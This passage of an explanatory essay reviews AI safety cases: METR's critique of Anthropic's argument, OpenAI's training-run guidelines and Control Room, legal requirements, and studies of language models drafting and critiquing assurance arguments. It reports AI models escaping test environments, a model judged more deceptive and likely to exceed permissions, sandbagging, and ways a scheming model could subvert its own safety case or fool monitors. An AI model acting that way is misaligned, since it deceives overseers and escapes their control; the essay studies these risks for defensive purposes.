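The two judgements are also about different things. METR's best guess about the level of risk was that it was low. But a safety case has to meet a burden of proof, so a reviewer who finds the argument inadequate should reject the case even if the system is probably safe. The October review was a rejection by that standard.

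### Prose compared with a graph

Anthropic's numbered claims gave METR much of what a graph provides, because METR could say which claim it doubted and how serious the doubt was. Prose also suits claims that come in degrees. "Somewhat unlikely" is awkward in CAE, where a claim is supposed to be true or false. In prose, an author can also easily add that Opus 4 may still misbehave in rare situations.

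But numbering does not show how the claims combine. METR complained in 2025 that it could not tell which evidence in the pilot would have changed the conclusion if the result had been different. METR's own tables have the same weakness. In March 2026, METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals, yet agreed with the overall conclusion. The tables alone do not show why this uncertainty did not change that conclusion. In a graph, METR would have had to show another branch strong enough to support the conclusion without the uncertain claim.

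A graph could also make redactions less damaging. An author can redact evidence but leave the claim it supports visible, so readers know how much of the argument they are taking on trust.

Access seems to have mattered more than notation, though. METR found the mistake about training by questioning Anthropic, whereas *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* drew on a detailed graph but little contact with DeepMind. A graph might have prompted the question about training, but the answer was in Anthropic's internal records.

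### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is sceptical of centring safety work on safety cases. He thinks developers are unlikely to produce strong ones in time. If very powerful AI arrives within about four years, he expects companies to fall short on both cybersecurity and protection against scheming. He also doubts that a company without a strong case would slow down voluntarily.

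His other main objection is that writing a safety case distorts researchers' thinking, because they have to argue that a model is safe. He worries that people will build tests that count in a model's favour if it passes but change nobody's plans if it fails. He would prefer companies to report risks and researchers to gather evidence of danger that outsiders can understand. His colleague Buck Shlegeris makes the related point that safety researchers pay too much attention to scenarios with enough political will for burdensome precautions.

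A small survey of experts collected replies to such doubts. Only two people, Joshua Clymer and an anonymous expert, answered by email, and the other replies came from published work, so the survey is a better guide to the arguments than to how many experts hold each view.

Clymer disagrees with Greenblatt about how safety cases affect researchers' thinking. He expects most of their value to come from making that thinking clearer. Working on safety cases made him take seriously failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. The anonymous expert replied that companies want to release potentially unsafe systems and should therefore have to argue that they are safe enough. Buhl and colleagues add that writing an argument down can expose its gaps.

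Clymer thinks developers could already write comprehensive safety cases for current systems, but that publishing them is more work than it is worth. For AI far beyond human ability, he doubts that anyone will be able to give high assurance for at least five years, but he thinks more than 90% confidence is possible if developers have a couple of years for careful research. They would start with a system they trust on limited tasks, have it help build and check a slightly more capable successor, and repeat the process. He agrees with Greenblatt that risk reports are a better goal for now, since they take less work and do not determine whether development can proceed.

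Anthropic's experience supports Greenblatt on timing, because the company had been practising since 2025 and METR still found its August 2026 argument far from adequate. There was also little to force a pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by Mowshowitz, reports campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 of the scaling policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

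The evidence on distorted thinking is more mixed. The pilot was called a risk report, but in its introduction Anthropic says it will "argue" that its models pose no significant risk of this kind, and METR thought the report overstated some of the evidence. This suggests that a new name, such as Haddon-Cave's "risk case", is not enough to change how authors think. However, Anthropic raised its own risk rating in August and published a list of ways its argument could be wrong. The mistake about training also supports Clymer's view that explicit arguments are useful, since it came to light after someone at METR wrote the assumption down and asked whether it was true. But that person had no need to show that the model was safe.

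## Proposals to extend safety cases from release to training

Most of the cases described so far are arguments that a finished model is safe to use. By that point, the developer has already made most of the decisions that shape the model's behaviour, and safety engineers have criticised AI researchers for starting so late. Their criticism gained support between July and September 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of their test environments at least twice. An argument about release would not have covered these incidents.

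### Good decisions and clean tests

Feakins and colleagues, who made the comparison with aircraft engines, do not object to testing. Manufacturers test what a bird strike does to a propeller, for example, but that test is one step in a longer argument about engineers' design choices.

Evidence about how a model was built matters most when a test is misleading. Suppose two companies each report that their model failed a test of knowledge about biological weapons. The first has no other evidence, while the second also removed the relevant papers from its training data. If the first company's model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the company has no valid evidence for its claim. The second company has some reason to believe its claim even if the test is unreliable, because its model wasn't trained on those papers.

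Feakins and colleagues want developers to include such decisions in the case. Another example is whether to adopt a design that performs better but reasons in a form people cannot read. Managers would have to consider this before building anything. Feakins and colleagues also want the case to continue through release until the company retires the model. Clymer and colleagues had said their framework could be adapted to decisions about continuing training, but they concentrated on deployment. A 2025 paper by Hilton and colleagues at AISI suggested separate cases for separate stages, such as one for pretraining (the first and longest phase of training). Feakins and colleagues think separate cases hide how decisions at one stage affect the next.

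The criticism applies more to the templates researchers have produced than to their proposals. Buhl and colleagues defined a safety case as addressing whether a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and they count design, training and fine-tuning as development. But the arguments in the detailed templates that followed rely mostly on tests.

The comparison with engineering is also imperfect. An engineer can often predict how a part will behave from the properties of its metal, but a developer who filters data or changes a reward usually has to test the resulting model to find out whether the change worked. Much of the evidence about design therefore consists of more test results. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not transfer to AI, including mathematical proofs about software, which are already difficult to apply to simpler programs.

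Their argument about organisations is stronger. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, but argue that the opposite may be true, since a dangerous and opaque system needs a careful organisation around it. The mistake about training that METR uncovered at Anthropic came from internal miscommunication, which no test of the model would have revealed.

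### A graph with three stages

To show what they have in mind, Feakins and colleagues drew a GSN graph for two hazards. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while hiding different ones. The other is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The upper part looks like this, with shortened wording:

```
Goal: The frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact
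      in its operational context.
  Strategy: argue over the identified hazardous events
  Confidence point: is the list of events complete and relevant?
    Goal: The risk of deceptive alignment is sufficiently controlled.
      Strategy: argue over controls throughout the system's life
        Goal: Controls during development are sufficient.
        Goal: Controls at deployment are sufficient.
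        Goal: Controls after deployment are sufficient.
    Goal: The capability for hazardous CBRN output is sufficiently
          controlled.
      (the same strategy and three goals)
```

Lower goals and evidence sit beneath the three stages. These are the main ones:

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment | Debate, or supervision of each step, made the model's reasoning more faithful | Faithfulness rose by X% |
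| Deceptive alignment | Study of the model's internals improved understanding of its situational awareness | Under X% of examples showed such awareness |
| Deceptive alignment | Monitoring after deployment detects unfaithful reasoning | X% accuracy compared with human evaluators |
| CBRN | Steps taken before pretraining limit the model's ability | Filtering the data cut harmful outputs by X% compared with earlier models |
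| CBRN | Later training limits the output of what the model did learn | Harmful outputs fell by X% |
| CBRN | Written rules and oversight limit the output | Red-teamers needed more than X hours to get past them |
| CBRN | Monitoring after deployment detects harmful output | An X% control rate |
| CBRN | Identity checks limit malicious users' access | Tiered access, and fine-tuning only for identified organisations |

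("Faithful" reasoning is written reasoning that reflects how the model really reached its answer.)

The graph is a pattern for developers to fill in, so it can reasonably leave out the numbers. But several claims would not adequately support the goals above them whatever the value of X. Faithfulness can rise from an earlier level without making the risk low, as the goal above it requires. Better understanding of a model's situational awareness does not control anything by itself. If few examples show awareness, the model may lack it or the tools may have missed it.

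A monitor's accuracy could be the most misleading figure. If one transcript in 10,000 contains deception, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.99% of the time. A reviewer would need to know what share of deceptive transcripts a monitor catches.

The evidence about CBRN weapons is better, because each measure would plausibly make harm less likely. Whether the measures are sufficient depends on figures the graph does not ask for. Suppose that filtering stops 60% of dangerous answers, later training stops 80% of the rest and monitoring stops 90% of what remains. If the three work independently, 0.8% get through:

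$$0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.008$$

From 50,000 dangerous requests, that leaves 400 answers. A skilled attacker who gets past one measure may also be better at getting past the others, in which case more would get through. (The figures are invented.)

The graph requires all three goals to be met, so the case fails if controls at any one stage are insufficient. But controls after deployment are partly there to make up for weaknesses in training, and the word "sufficient" doesn't specify how much each stage must achieve given the others. The developer would have to specify this.

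The lowest claims in Feakins and colleagues' own graph rest directly on evidence, as does C2.2 in AISI's template, which they criticised. GSN allows this, but a side-warrant would help most at these steps. Even so, the graph gives a reviewer more to question than a set of final test scores would. A reviewer can ask what the developer filtered, and the confidence point shows that someone must justify the list of hazards.

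The paper places an ordinary risk management process above the graph. The developer tries to eliminate each hazard, reduces what it cannot eliminate, and records what is left for a named risk owner to accept. The developer cannot remove all CBRN knowledge from an enormous training set, so it trains the model to refuse and then adds another method for the requests that still succeed. A fix may also cause a new problem, as when training on human ratings makes a model more sycophantic. In the paper's example, the risk owner may knowingly accept that.

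### From the model to the people around it

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, widen the case in another direction. Habli also worked on the three-stage graph. "BIG" is short for balanced, integrated and grounded: the case weighs safety against other values, connects technical claims to social ones, and keeps to established safety practice. It has four parts:

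- The ethics argument covers safety alongside values such as privacy, fairness and human autonomy, and justifies any trade-offs to the people they affect.
- The system argument covers the hazards of the whole system, such as a self-driving car, and the controls on them, including human oversight.
- The purpose-specific model argument covers a model trained for one job, such as recognising pedestrians, and whether its training and test data suit that job.
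- The general-purpose model argument covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards in models that developers built without a particular final system in mind.

An AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis could recommend a drug that raises blood pressure when the patient's is already high. A claim that this risk is low depends partly on the technical claim that training penalised the model for such advice. It also depends on whether hospital staff can challenge a recommendation. Habli and colleagues point out that people may be unable to exercise oversight if their workplace makes them afraid to disagree with the AI, a problem that a review of the model alone would miss.

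"The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases" calls most work on frontier models "upstream" because that work considers a model's capabilities apart from any particular use. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming is an example of such work. Under the BIG argument, the developer would have had to supply the model of the whole system that the outside reviewers drew for themselves.

Each of the BIG argument's four parts could be a long safety case in its own right, and Haddon-Cave had asked for short ones. The ethics argument also lets a developer trade some safety for another value, which is sometimes right, but a reviewer would want to know who agreed to it. The general-purpose part, which matters most for frontier models, still relies on capability tests, audits and red-teaming, and the paper describes the available templates for it as preliminary. The BIG argument shows where an inability or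 control argument belongs in a wider case, but making one remains about as difficult as before.

### Claims tied to live indicators

A safety case that covers a system's whole life has to change as the system does. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Cârlan and colleagues, proposes software that helps developers notice when a claim may no longer be true. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where engineers attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and if the measurement crosses that limit, the claim is in doubt and someone has to review it.

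The team demonstrated this on AISI's cyberattack template. In the earlier invented example, the system scored 22% at finding flaws, against a limit of 40%. The developer could track the best score anyone has achieved with the same model and newer supporting software, and set an alarm at 30%:

```
Indicator: best known score on the flaw-finding tasks
Alarm: 30%
If it goes off:
    mark the claim "stays under the limit at finding flaws"
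    mark every claim that depends on it
    send the marked claims to a named reviewer
    restrict or withdraw the model if the review fails
```

An argument graph is most useful in the second step, because software can follow the links upwards and find everything the new score affects. People still have to decide whether the argument holds, so Cârlan and colleagues call the revision semi-automated.

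Indicators work well for gradual, expected changes, but much less well for dangers nobody listed and harm that happens faster than a review. The team acknowledges that getting the original argument right remains especially important for the most severe risks, because a developer cannot wait for a catastrophe to show that a claim was false. Leading indicators, such as rising test scores or blocked escape attempts, are therefore more useful for these risks than counts of accidents.

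During training, a model can change from one week to the next, so the safety case for an early version may not apply to a later one. A developer would need to track indicators during the training run and be able to stop it.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI had practical reasons to want both. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. On 20 September, a research model in training got past the company's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

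On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. For now, it calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

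The documentation covers three kinds of safeguard: training that discourages misaligned behaviour, containment of the model, and monitoring of what it does. A Chinese article by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the company would use it:

1. The training team writes the case.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
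3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its contents.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company starts a plan for pausing every run that relies on it.

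Senior leaders responsible for a training run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate the cause and publish its findings.

The dissent report is the most promising of these steps. It gives someone the job Leveson recommended and resembles a small counter-case. Its value depends on how free the writer is to displease colleagues who want the training run to go ahead. The pause rule is close to a dynamic safety case, but someone has to notice that the new problem affects the argument.

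The guidelines are narrower than the through-life case that Feakins and colleagues want. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. Feakins and colleagues criticised the work by Hilton and colleagues for making a separate case for one stage. A separate case has a practical advantage for OpenAI, which cannot wait for evidence about how customers use the model before deciding whether to continue a training run. The company would still need to carry the assumptions of the training case into the later ones.

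In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines and thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. But he doubted that following all of them would produce a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted the company to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That is sensible if incidents are to serve as indicators, because blocked attempts are early evidence that a claim about alignment is wrong.

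His main doubt seems justified, because a developer could complete every step and still have no clear claim about how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues require a safety case to be about outcomes, but most of the guidelines concern process. The guidelines specify who reviews the argument and which safeguards it covers, but leave the team to work out why those safeguards are enough.

### What OpenAI says it now uses

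In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. Alignment and controls on the wider system matter more once a model has broader access. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

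These reviews can affect whether a model is released. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, after tests found it more deceptive about what it had done and more likely to exceed its permissions. However, that decision was about release and relied on tests of a finished model.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, an OpenAI system that checks whether each research job has permission to keep using a model. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. After a decision to stop a job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. Detecting a problem and deciding whether to stop the job probably take longer. In August, OpenAI was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they had to pause the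 work.

The link makes a safety case binding, because a researcher without one cannot run the job. But if hundreds of small experiments need approval, teams will be tempted to reuse a standard text, and the result could be what Haddon-Cave called paper safety. Reusing a case is reasonable for similar jobs in the same environment, provided somebody checks that the new job is similar.

Outsiders cannot yet judge which of these has happened. OpenAI has published its guidelines and an account of its process, but no complete safety case for a training run appears to be public. Anthropic's risk reports come closest, but they cover finished models.

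Some independent evidence should follow. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), whose work it describes as complementing its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims:

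```
A1: Training did not give models a reason to subvert safeguards.
A2: Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
A3: Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
A4: The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.
```

A2 and A3 depend heavily on A4. If a model could plan without leaving readable traces, a clean record in tests and in use would be much weaker evidence. Most release cases lack A1, and checking it requires training data and records that outsiders rarely see. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

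### What the law requires

OpenAI is going further here than the law requires. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework to explain how its practices align with emerging legal requirements, and named the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

The European code comes closer to requiring a safety case. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These are two of the main things a reviewer looks for in a safety case. The code does not prescribe claims, argument steps or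 a graph, and the public may see only a summary. It expects companies to assess risks during development, but the report is normally due when the model goes on the market.

California's act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company considers whether its safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally. Developers must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using models internally. But a developer can meet the reporting duty by describing what it assessed and found, without a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

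Neither text requires a developer to get a safety case approved before a training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internally deployed models that might evade oversight. A model still in training could easily fall outside it, so the September guidelines bind OpenAI mainly because it has chosen to follow them. British offshore operators, by contrast, must produce a safety case by law. Feakins and colleagues regard the lack of comparable rules and standards as one of the biggest obstacles, because AI developers have no agreed basis for deriving detailed safety requirements. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

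## Language models as writers and checkers of safety cases

A company that needs a new safety case for every training run could use language models to write them faster. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) point to interest from the US Federal Aviation Administration and quote the suggestion that certification documents "can also be auto generated". They asked whether scientific evidence supported the enthusiasm. Some does, but most of it concerns small cases and models that newer ones have since surpassed.

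### Writing the graph

In an early experiment, *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation*, Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to recreate two published GSN cases, one for an X-ray scanner and one for software that judges road conditions from tyre noise. They varied whether the prompt included background on the system and the rules of GSN, and collected 32 cases. Three raters compared each case with the published original on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The averages were 3.4 for the scanner and 3.0 for the tyre software, or "moderately correct".

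An automatic measure of similarity in meaning gave scores that look much better, 0.87 and 0.89 out of 1, but it did not reflect an improvement that people could see. For the tyre software, adding both the background and the GSN rules improved the raters' average from 3.5 to 2.5, while the automatic score stayed at about 0.90.

In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) scored nodes and links separately, using 32 generated cases from Sivakumar's team and 185 from another study. The generated cases matched 99% of the experts' nodes in the first set and 75% in the second, but their links scored only 0.18 and 0.50 out of 1. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that language models capture the content of a case more reliably than its structure.

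Both halves of that conclusion are uncertain. The original datasets contained only the text of the nodes, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had GPT-4o add the links, which partly explains the low scores. Their node score is calculated by pairing nodes to maximize total similarity, with no minimum similarity for a match. A generated case with more nodes than the expert's would therefore score 100% regardless of what text its nodes contained. In the first set, the generated cases averaged 16 nodes and the experts' cases averaged fewer than 12.

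*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that also searches a company's documents for evidence. The team tested it on a wildfire monitoring product that must comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. An agent built on a Qwen model wrote 70 CAE cases covering seven of the act's requirements. Of the 356 evidence nodes, 307 (86%) cited a source. The team says this measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. The other 49 nodes may be just as useful, because they show where the company lacks a document or the agent failed to find one.

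The team also trained a small model to judge whether one node supports another, and tested it on an independent auditor's records for the same product. It was right 88% of the time, but on at most 30 pairs of statements, so it made about three or four mistakes. The team created examples of missing support by pairing nodes that had no direct link, such as a piece of evidence and an unrelated claim. A model trained this way could learn to detect misplaced evidence, but it would be less likely to detect that a relevant document was out of date, which was the problem with the Nimrod's figure for fuel leaks.

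### What a match with an expert proves

A model that reproduces an expert's diagram can supply what a case of that kind usually contains, which is useful for a first draft. But matching the diagram is poor evidence that the system is safe, or even that the draft is a good argument.

In the X-ray case, for example, two of the four evidence nodes are labelled "Testing results". A model can write those words, and score well for doing so, when nobody has tested anything. The expert may also be wrong. A perfect copy of the Nimrod safety case would have repeated its mistaken claim that crews used the hot-air duct only when starting the engines. If the expert's case was published, it may have been in the model's training data, and then a match shows only that the model remembers it.

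A mismatch also proves little. GPT-4's X-ray case had a goal, compliance with safety standards, that the original lacked but could reasonably have included. Two competent engineers would also draw different graphs for the same scanner. A better test would give the model a real system's records, containing known faults, and count how many of them its graph reveals.

### Finding the flaws

Asking a language model to raise objections to a safety case is safer than asking it to write one, because a person can discard a weak objection but may not notice a false claim in a finished argument graph.

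In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Lutz and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and asked for every defeater it could find. The claims came from two cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one about whether a drone has enough battery for its mission. Human analysts had written 123 defeaters for the two cases. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched over a third and missed fewer than 15%, although it had no description of either system. It also suggested five plausible new defeaters for the drone case, including that the drone might use extra power avoiding obstacles such as birds that attack it.

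Many of the 17 defeaters the model missed questioned an assumption that the claim left unstated. For example, one claim at CERN concerned the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model's suggestions did not include that question. Side-warrants are meant to expose unstated assumptions, so the model was weakest where an argument graph most needs criticism. Some of its other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, but the paper does not report how many, so a reader cannot tell how much sorting an analyst would have to do.

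Judging the quality of generated defeaters is a separate research problem. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) takes 171 of them, written for the CERN case and a car's cruise control, and measures how much human reviewers agreed on their quality before trying to automate the review. This is the right order, because an automatic grade means little if people cannot agree on the correct one.

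In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked models to review whole cases. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 960 reviews of four published GSN cases, including one for a painkiller pump. When the models had step-by-step instructions, their reviews were mostly informative but only moderately useful. DeepSeek-R1 did best. All four models sometimes reported problems that did not exist or missed goals that had no support. Gemini, for example, reported that two goals labelled G3 both lacked support, though one had it.

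The models gave the cases similar average marks but hardly agreed about individual cases. Their agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The measure counts a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement, which makes their agreement look somewhat lower than it was. The study had no expert review for comparison, and one member of the team rated all 960 of the models' reviews, so it shows how the reviews read to one informed person but not how many real flaws they identified.

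The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these and would probably overlook fewer unsupported goals, but ordinary software can find those anyway. These experiments can't show whether newer models are better at questioning what a claim leaves out, which matters more.

### Fluent cases that nobody understands

Barrett and colleagues point out in their August 2026 paper on understanding that a good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. A case generated by a model gives no such evidence, even if it is excellent. The officials who signed off the Nimrod case had not read the reports, but somebody had written them, whereas it is possible that no person has thought through the argument in a generated case.

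Polished writing makes this harder to notice. Barrett and colleagues use the term "pathological coherence" for a case that is coherent only because its authors left out awkward facts or played down dissent. *Defeater Cards* also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A model could easily produce a hundred weak doubts and refute them all, which would make the graph look thoroughly tested.

### A model in its own safety case

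The second danger arises when a model helps to write or judge the safety case for itself or its successor. A scheming model could leave out a hazard, overstate the evidence, make the case too complicated to follow or press staff to accept it. Barrett and colleagues argue that a safety case has to cover all of these routes to harm.

A model can also weaken a safety case unintentionally. A model that reviews a case written by another copy of itself is likely to share that copy's blind spots, like the 50 copies in the forecasting panel. If a company uses today's model to write the tests for the next one, a mistake in the tests could carry over from one generation to the next.

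For a coding agent, Barrett and colleagues propose three claims that a company should be able to defend:

- Nothing the agent writes while coding, including its comments and tests, counts as evidence until somebody has checked it independently.
- The agent did not write or change the tools that produce the evidence.
- The safety case, the review and the decision are outside the agent's permissions, and the company enforces this.

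They also list objections. Tests written by the agent are part of the evidence that its code is safe, which counts against the first claim. An AI company would find the second claim especially hard to defend if it planned, as some have, to rely on AI to solve AI safety. The third claim is so far only a policy, which an agent or a hurried engineer could ignore.

### Checking the person who decides

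Barrett and colleagues respond to both dangers by testing the decision-maker as well as the case. The person who approves a system has to show an understanding of four things:

- **The safety justification:** the claims, arguments and evidence.
- **The system in context:** what the company will deploy, and its surroundings.
- **The decision:** what it is for, and what follows if it is wrong.
- **The choice of decision:** why the company is deciding this question and not another.

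The last can invalidate the other three. For example, a manager might understand everything about a coding agent without asking whether training the programmers would solve the same problem.

For each of the four, the person has to show five abilities. These are some of the tests the team devised for the system in context:

| Ability | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Reason | With the case closed, reconstruct how the agent's actions could lead to each kind of harm |
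| Explain | Describe the risks in one page for a production-line operator, who must then be able to answer basic questions |
| Predict | Say how hidden changes, such as halving the reviewers' capacity, would affect the claims |
| Challenge | Find the errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are |
| Revise | State what evidence would reverse the recommendation |

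Nobody can understand every part of a large case, so the method lets a decision-maker rely on a specialist for some parts, provided the decision-maker says so and explains why the specialist deserves trust. This can create a long chain, in which a chief executive defers to a technical director, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how to judge whether such a chain is sound.

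The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they don't fully understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must close the gap, justify relying on someone else or postpone the decision. Otherwise, they can just note the gap. The register is the most practical part of the method because it lets the decision-maker admit to not knowing something, which this kind of document usually doesn't allow.

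### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, the invented robotics company that hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's scheming case for a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The case relied on Google's own oversight, and its threshold for severe harm was too high for RobotCorp. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp could not accept a loss above $10 million or a single death. RobotCorp also had to consider honest mistakes as well as scheming. The team concludes that AI developers should supply safety cases that state the conditions under which they hold, as makers of industrial components already do.

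The new argument looks like this, in shortened form:

```
C0: Within three months, the agent causes unacceptable
    harm with a probability below 1 in 10,000.
  C1: through human malice                below 1 in 20,000
  C2: without human malice                below 1 in 20,000
    C2.1: through mistakes                below 1 in 40,000
    C2.2: through scheming                below 1 in 40,000
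      PC: by way of the robots' code      below 1 in 40,000
        Leg 1: The agent is unable to scheme.
        Leg 2: Physical limits on the robots prevent harm.
        Leg 3: Checks on the code catch harmful changes.
      NP: by way of the company's systems       (no figure)
```

The team left C1 and C2.1 to separate safety cases, which it did not write. Leg 1 is what remains of Google's argument, and the team expects to delete it. Leg 3, the most developed, assumes an opponent that codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer and can spread an attack over many small changes. To catch such an attack, RobotCorp would examine the agent's whole history of changes together, use checking tools that fail in different ways, and have two people review any change that affects safety without first seeing the agent's explanation. All the evidence for this leg is still "to be gathered".

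One of the 18 defeaters on the team's list is that the target of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation, and this defeater remains open. The limits set by halving that target, and then halving it again, are therefore unexplained too. In addition, PC takes up the whole allowance for scheming, so if there is any risk under NP, the limits no longer guarantee C0.

Deriving the target would have to start from how much risk the people exposed could reasonably accept. If RobotCorp renewed the claim every three months, the target would allow about a 1 in 2,500 chance of harm per year. Suppose the harm is one death. For illustration, if 100 people work near the robots and share the risk equally, each has a 1 in 250,000 chance of dying per year, compared with 1 in 25,000 if there are only ten. The same target could therefore be strict in one factory and lax in another, and the case gives no way to tell which.

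The missing derivation also turns up in the register, where it has one of the lowest ratings:

| Item | How well understood | Does the decision depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal design of Gemini 2.5 | Its role only | No |
| How well the checks on code perform | Its role only | Yes |
| How anyone arrived at 1 in 10,000 | Not at all | Yes |
| The cost of refusing or delaying the agent | Not at all | Yes |

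Under the method's rule, the last three entries should block the decision until someone deals with them, but the team does not record that anyone did. By then, the team had already made RobotCorp's decision easier by changing it from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls. Real projects often do this, and it is better than approving a weak case. But even this smaller decision requires comparing costs and benefits, which the team admits it did not do.

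When the team compared its case with British guidance on disloyal employees, it found that it had overlooked the possibility of the agent manipulating staff or helping an outsider get into the company's systems. When members who had helped build the case wrote their statements, they also discovered that they did not understand parts of it.

### Tests that nobody has taken

Barrett and colleagues designed the tests of understanding but did not run them on any decision-maker. Team members played both the expert and the decision-maker in the trial, and four of them each wrote a statement about only one of the four things to be understood. The team does not yet have a test of whether someone can revise the safety justification, and several of the existing tests rely on people marking their own answers.

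So it is unknown whether someone who passes the tests would make better decisions. To find out, researchers could give managers a generated case with several serious planted errors, run the tests, and see whether those who did well were more likely to reject the case. The same case would also test a language model more fairly than comparing its diagram with an expert's.

Some tests require people to work without automated help, because a manager could otherwise ask a model to write the explanation, the predictions and the list of doubts. One team member felt uneasy after reading the argument about oversight because nothing seemed to be missing. They wrote that a well-built argument can make people feel they understand before they actually do.
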